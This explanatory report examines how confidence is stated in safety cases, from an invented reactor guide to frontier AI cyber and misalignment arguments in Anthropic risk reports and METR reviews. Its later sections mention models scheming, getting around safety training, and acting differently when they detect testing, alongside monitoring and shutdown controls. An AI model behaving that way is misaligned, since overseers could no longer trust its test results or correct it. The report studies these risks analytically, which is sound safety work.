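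The confidence figure in their example is low, but they would expect a case that passed their other checks to have strong evidence, a sound argument and expert agreement. They think this contrast would rightly lead a decision maker to ask questions. One question should be whether the method explains the low figure, because multiplying many ratings can produce a low figure by itself.

The four parts of the diagram also overlap. If the reactor's assessors doubt the test oracle, their doubts lower both the evidence rating and the 0.93. An executive who sees a mediocre evidence rating next to 0.93 may then lower the figure again for the same doubts. EFSA's rule about uncertainties the experts have already allowed for would prevent this, and the diagram needs a similar note.

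Barrett and colleagues prefer pictures to text where possible, but the experiments in EFSA's review give less support for that. Savelli and Joslyn showed people a forecast temperature range with a stated probability. When a picture showed the range and a separate key gave the probability, people tended to focus on one end of the range. Savelli and Joslyn think they mistook the range for the day's change in temperature. This is close to the mistake with 0.07, because both treat the forecaster's or assessor's uncertainty as variation in the world. People misread the forecast this way much less often when a sentence gave the range and the probability together, and the pictures had no advantage over text alone.

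Barrett and colleagues also suggest showing executives a probability curve. In its checklist for communicators, EFSA advises against such curves for non-technical readers, who easily misunderstand them. It recommends giving a few results instead, such as a central estimate and the range that the experts are 90 percent certain contains the true value. Technical training may not help much. In an older study of nine kinds of graph by Ibrekk and Morgan, engineers and people without a technical background gave similar answers.

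The "sentencing statement", which Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby, is a written judgement by the person who evaluated the case. It gives a verdict, then reasons for trusting it, under headings such as "I understand the system" and "I have actively explored doubts". The evaluator also names evidence that could disprove the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want the statement to explain how the top claim relates to the criteria for deploying the system.

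Such a statement would complement an interpretation guide. It records why the evaluator accepts or rejects the case, and an executive may find that more useful than the figure. But none of its headings covers what 0.93 means, and an evaluator could fill them in with stock phrases. Bloomfield and Rushby's version also lets the evaluator find the system unsafe or the case insufficient for a judgement. Barrett and colleagues' example has only a favourable verdict, so anyone using it as a template should restore the other two.

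Barrett and colleagues want developers to test their material in randomised trials with the people who will use it, supported by focus groups or usability studies. The designers should stay out of the feedback sessions. Readers should be able to understand the main message and key figures without consulting another document, and the material should help them make an informed decision.

A trial for the reactor could give one group of readers the figure alone and another the figure with a guide, then ask both groups for the chance of failure on the next demand. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 80 readers in each group to detect a fall in misreadings from 40 to 20 percent. Recruiting that many regulators and executives would be hard. Of the 57 papers that Hart and colleagues reviewed, only four reported experiments with decision makers, policy advisers or interest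 groups. Most of the others used students or members of the public.

### Should the guide mention the 7 percent?

Barrett and colleagues advise stating risks negatively, because positive wording may encourage people to take them. Patients, for example, are more willing to take a drug when told of a 90 percent chance of no side effects than when told of a 10 percent chance of side effects. For the reactor, this advice would replace "0.93 confidence" with "0.07 doubt".

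EFSA does the opposite in short messages and gives the experts' certainty about the more likely outcome. Hart and colleagues argue that if experts give an event a probability of 5 percent, calling them "5 percent certain" that it will happen is misleading, because they are 95 percent certain that it won't. Barrett and colleagues are worried about the decision people will make, while EFSA's first concern is whether people understand what the experts concluded. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors give both versions, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving.

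In the drug example, both versions refer to a patient's chance of side effects. The reactor statement has two numbers, and the advice suits only one of them. It makes sense to replace "works at least 99.99 percent of the time" with "fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000", since both are about demands. But readers may mistake "0.07 doubt" for the chance of failure if it appears next to a claim about failure.

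The guide should give the 93 percent confidence first and then state the doubt in a full sentence: "There is a 7 percent probability that the system fails more often than 1 demand in 10,000." This keeps the negative framing but makes clear what the 7 percent refers to. Leaving out the 7 percent would not help, because readers can subtract 0.93 from 1 themselves.

Even this sentence could mislead some readers about how bad the system might be. Hohle and Teigen found that when people read that a chance is "more than" some percentage, most imagine a value close to it, even if much higher values are possible. Someone who reads "more often than 1 demand in 10,000" may likewise imagine 1 in 9,000, when the assessors have 1 in 100 in mind. So the guide also has to state how often the system would probably fail if the claim were false. It must then give the resulting chance of failure on the next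 demand, so that readers have no reason to use 0.07 instead.

### An illustrative guide for the reactor

The guide below is an example for the invented reactor, and nobody has tested it on readers. Its ratings and costs are also invented. The summary in the first row is short enough to fit on a slide with the figure.

| Heading | Text of the guide |
|---|---|
| Summary | The assessors are 93 percent certain that the protection system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. This decision requires at least 90 percent. |
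| The claim | Each time the reactor overheats, the chance that the system fails to shut it down is at most 1 in 10,000, under the operating conditions listed in the safety case. |
| What 0.93 means | It is the assessors' joint judgement of how probable it is that the claim is true. It is not the share of demands on which the system works, or the share of assessors who agree. |
| What 0.07 does not mean | It is not the chance that the system will fail. It is the probability that the system fails more often than 1 demand in 10,000, whether slightly more often or much more often. |
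| Method | The system handled 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. The assessors' doubts are that it did so by luck (0.01), that the test procedure was unsound (0.02), that the plant will run different software (0.01) and that the test oracle missed failures (0.03). They added these doubts to get 0.07, so the 0.93 already allows for all of them. Adding is cautious, because the doubts may overlap and the system could meet the limit even if the tests were flawed. |
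| If the claim is false | The system would probably fail on about 1 demand in 100, judging by the record of the same equipment at other plants. Allowing for both possibilities, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 1,260. The chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands is about 1 in 6. |
| Under other assumptions | Before their discussion, individual assessors put the doubt about the test oracle anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10. Those values would give an overall confidence between 0.95 and 0.86, and the lower figure would not be enough. If a system that misses the limit fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 6,100. If it fails every time, the chance is about 1 in 14. |
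| Threshold | The plant's owner and the regulator chose 0.90 before the assessment began. They estimated that a failed shutdown would cost about 900 times what the plant earns between demands, which makes the loss from relying on a false claim about nine times the benefit of relying on a true one. This assumes that a system that misses the limit fails on 1 demand in 100. If it fails on 1 in 50, the threshold rises to about 0.95, and 0.93 is too low. |
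| What would change the figure | If the system failed on its first demand, the probability that the claim is false would rise from 7 to 88 percent, and the plant would stop for a review. Evidence that the test oracle had missed a failure would also require a new assessment. |

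## How is confidence stated in safety cases for frontier AI?

The reactor's assessors started from 46,000 test demands. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, seldom have evidence of that kind. They have to argue about what attackers might do with a model, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the company would respond in time. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of such an argument, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates its risks in words such as "very low".

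### Seven days to stop a new kind of cyberattack

Barrett and colleagues started from a 2024 template for an "inability" argument, meaning an argument that a model isn't capable of causing a particular harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write the template. Its top claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", doesn't include a level of confidence.

One part of the template is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Nobody can test for these in advance because nobody knows what they would look like, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part with a hypothetical claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline. The seven-day limit is based on another claim in their argument, that no past attack of a novel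 type has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.

The seven-day claim rests on three subclaims. Each has some evidence and a side condition, for example, that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. Barrett and colleagues made up all the ratings to show how the method works.

| Stage | Subclaim | Evidence | Side condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
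| Revision | The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | The system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh rating, 0.8, is for the condition that the stages follow one another without delay. Multiplying everything gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Adding the seven doubts gives a worse result. They total 1.5, which would put confidence at −0.5, so Barrett and colleagues round it up to 0.

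They also worked backwards from a target of 0.95 and found that seven equal ratings would each have to be about 0.993 under either rule. They think this would be extremely difficult to justify, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would follow the emergency protocol and accept the cost of a shutdown. A complete case would have many more ratings and be even harder to justify.

The ratings are invented, so the 0.17 is not evidence about any real AI system. Under the method's rules, there shouldn't be a figure yet, because two defeaters are unresolved. One is that novel attacks carried out without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. The other is that executives under pressure might keep the system online. Until someone resolves these, the claims above them in the argument count as unsupported.

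Barrett and colleagues used the calculation to help decide which defeater to investigate first. They assumed that refuting the defeater about detection would raise the evidence rating from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the defeater about executives would raise confidence in the claim only to 0.20. They then scored each defeater by adding this gain in confidence to the probability that the defeater is correct, and dividing by the effort needed to investigate it. The scores were 1.38 for detection and 0.85 for executives. The gains of 0.08 and 0.03 are small compared with the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, so the confidence calculation had little effect on the scores. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the ranking would be the same.

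Doubt that remains after this work is harder to handle. Under the method, a developer may accept a remaining doubt only after assessing its risk. Here the doubt is whether monitoring would catch an unknown kind of attack, and the likelihood and consequences of an attack that nobody can describe seem hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand harm that nobody foresaw.

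### Why multiplication suits this argument

Barrett and colleagues were uneasy about multiplying the confidence values for subclaims, because this seemed to require the subclaims to be independent. The three stages might share a budget and a team, so a failure in one could make a failure in another more likely.

Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the example and concluded that multiplication is "exact" here because the stages form a conditional chain. For instance, the five days for revision run from detection, so the revision subclaim already assumes that detection succeeded.

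The stages therefore don't have to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.772 percent instead of 17 percent because they leave out the factor of 0.8 for the condition about delays.

The rule is exact only if the ratings are conditional. An assessor has to estimate the probability of a timely revision at a company that has detected a novel attack within a day. Such a company probably has a capable and well-funded team, so that probability may be higher than at an average company.

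Even then, the product is the probability of meeting all three deadlines, while the claim above them is about the total time. If detection takes two days and revision takes four, the system can still be offline on the seventh day. If this detection time applies in a further 20 percent of cases, the team then finishes the revision within four days with probability 0.7, and the removal rating stays at 0.56, confidence in the seven-day claim rises from 0.17 to about 0.24. Multiplication therefore gives a lower bound for this claim. Missing the seven-day limit also wouldn't necessarily cause serious harm, so the remaining doubt is not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

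### Fifty simulated experts

One established way to get real ratings is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of experts, so they ran the method with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

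They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and the answers were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities matched more closely how often events happened, even though some of the human forecasts were more than six months more up to date. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who answers "40 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events were more likely.

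The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was correct. It gave 69 percent to the claim that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67 percent to the claim that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. Its lowest estimate, 19 percent, was for the claim that models scheme and get around their safety training. The standard deviations over ten repetitions were between 4 and 7 percentage points. The panel did not produce the values 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56.

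Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a strength, and it is useful for an outside reviewer, who could rerun the procedure to check that the developer hadn't picked a convenient answer. But ten similar results show only that the procedure is stable. All 50 simulated experts are the same model, so if it learned something false about how companies behave from its training data, changing its role from economist to policy analyst may not correct the error. The final average also gives the most weight to the experts whose answers varied least between rounds, which could favor those that ignored good arguments.

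The estimates don't separate the defeaters well either. Seven of the eight fall between 62 and 73 percent, although the defeaters concern things as different as biased evaluators and attackers' private datasets. A current model might do much better than GPT-4o-mini. To find out, researchers would need past defeaters that are now known to be true or false, just as the Metaculus questions had known answers. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

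### A criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their success in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of the method that made them useful there. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with the tests before release as one step among many.

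The paper says little about confidence directly, but this point is relevant to it. An AI safety case that covers only the final tests lacks the evidence of good development that Britain's nuclear regulator mainly relies on for software, so a doubt about the tests affects nearly everything in the case.

Feakins and colleagues report that the vast majority of analyses in this field are qualitative. They accept that approach and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. Their own example, an argument about models that hide their aims and models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, contains no confidence figures.

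They also point out that ordinary risk assessment, which combines probability and severity, breaks down if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, because the severity is in effect infinite. The break-even rule has the same problem, because the required confidence approaches 1 as the loss grows without limit, and no real safety case could reach that level. Feakins and colleagues turn to the ALARP principle, under which a company may accept a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of avoiding it is disproportionate, so somebody still has to decide how small a chance is tolerable.

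The research that Feakins and colleagues criticise does address some of this. In one of the founding papers, Clymer and colleagues (2024) noted that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training a model. Others discuss steps during development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but find them too brief.

They also compare the capability levels in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks with the safety integrity levels of engineering standards. Both determine which precautions a developer should take, but a capability level describes what a model can do and, unlike a safety integrity level, doesn't come with a range of failure probabilities. If a company announces that a model has reached a capability level, a decision maker can find out which safeguards should be in place, but not how confident anyone is that they work.

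Readers could mistake some percentages in AI safety research for confidence values. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. These figures measure how often models misbehaved in tests. Confidence that the rate will also stay below 1 percent in real use is separate, and depends partly on whether the models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

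### How Anthropic words its ratings

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Readers can't tell from that phrase alone whether "very low" is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and for a catastrophe that difference could determine whether the risk is acceptable. The phrase also doesn't separate the size of the risk from confidence in the estimate.

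An outside review helps with the second problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, agreed with the rating but found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A decision maker can therefore see that the agreement depends partly on those weeks of use, and can judge how much that evidence is worth. A few weeks without an incident is evidence against problems that would appear quickly, but much weaker evidence against rare ones. A disaster that happens on average once in ten years has about a 99 percent chance of not happening in a given six weeks.

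The same rating can have much weaker support. Anthropic's February risk report also rated the risk from models automating research and development "very low". Another review by METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, and raised significant problems with the rigour of the argument. Someone who saw only the two ratings would have thought the two cases equally good.

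In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating does not show how much the estimated risk rose. It is also unclear whether the models had become more dangerous or the incidents had shown that the earlier rating was too favourable.

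For another risk, the earlier rating does seem to have been too favourable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Records of such corrections begin to give assessors the track record they usually lack.

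The commentary also describes Anthropic's August rating for automated research as "low", but held "with noticeably less conviction". The company's best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to rule out a dangerous ability. A summary that gave only the rating "low" would omit this loss of confidence.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more informative than a single rating because it divides the argument into claims and states a likelihood in each. Four of them support the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the company's tests for misalignment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how the company trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

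Whether four such judgements together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much the arguments overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent. The combined doubt is about 0.5 percent if the four arguments are independent in the sense required for multiplying doubts, but 20 percent if the strongest argument already covers everything in the others. Some overlap seems probable because all four rely on the same company's understanding of its own models.

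A later claim is that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A decision maker can see from this wording, as they could not from an overall rating, that Anthropic puts only moderate trust in its safeguards if such misalignment exists. Much of the case therefore depends on there being no such misalignment. To calculate a risk, the decision maker would also need numbers. If "very unlikely" meant 1 percent and the safeguards worked 60 percent of the time, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be at most 0.4 percent. If "very unlikely" meant 10 percent, which is within the range American intelligence analysts use for the phrase, the limit would be 4 percent.

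The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. As with the panel of 50, agreement from a model that the company trained is weaker support than independent agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided an outside view for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Barrett and colleagues require a more thorough review for high expert agreement, so a decision maker should ask what the reviewers could check before treating their review as confirmation.
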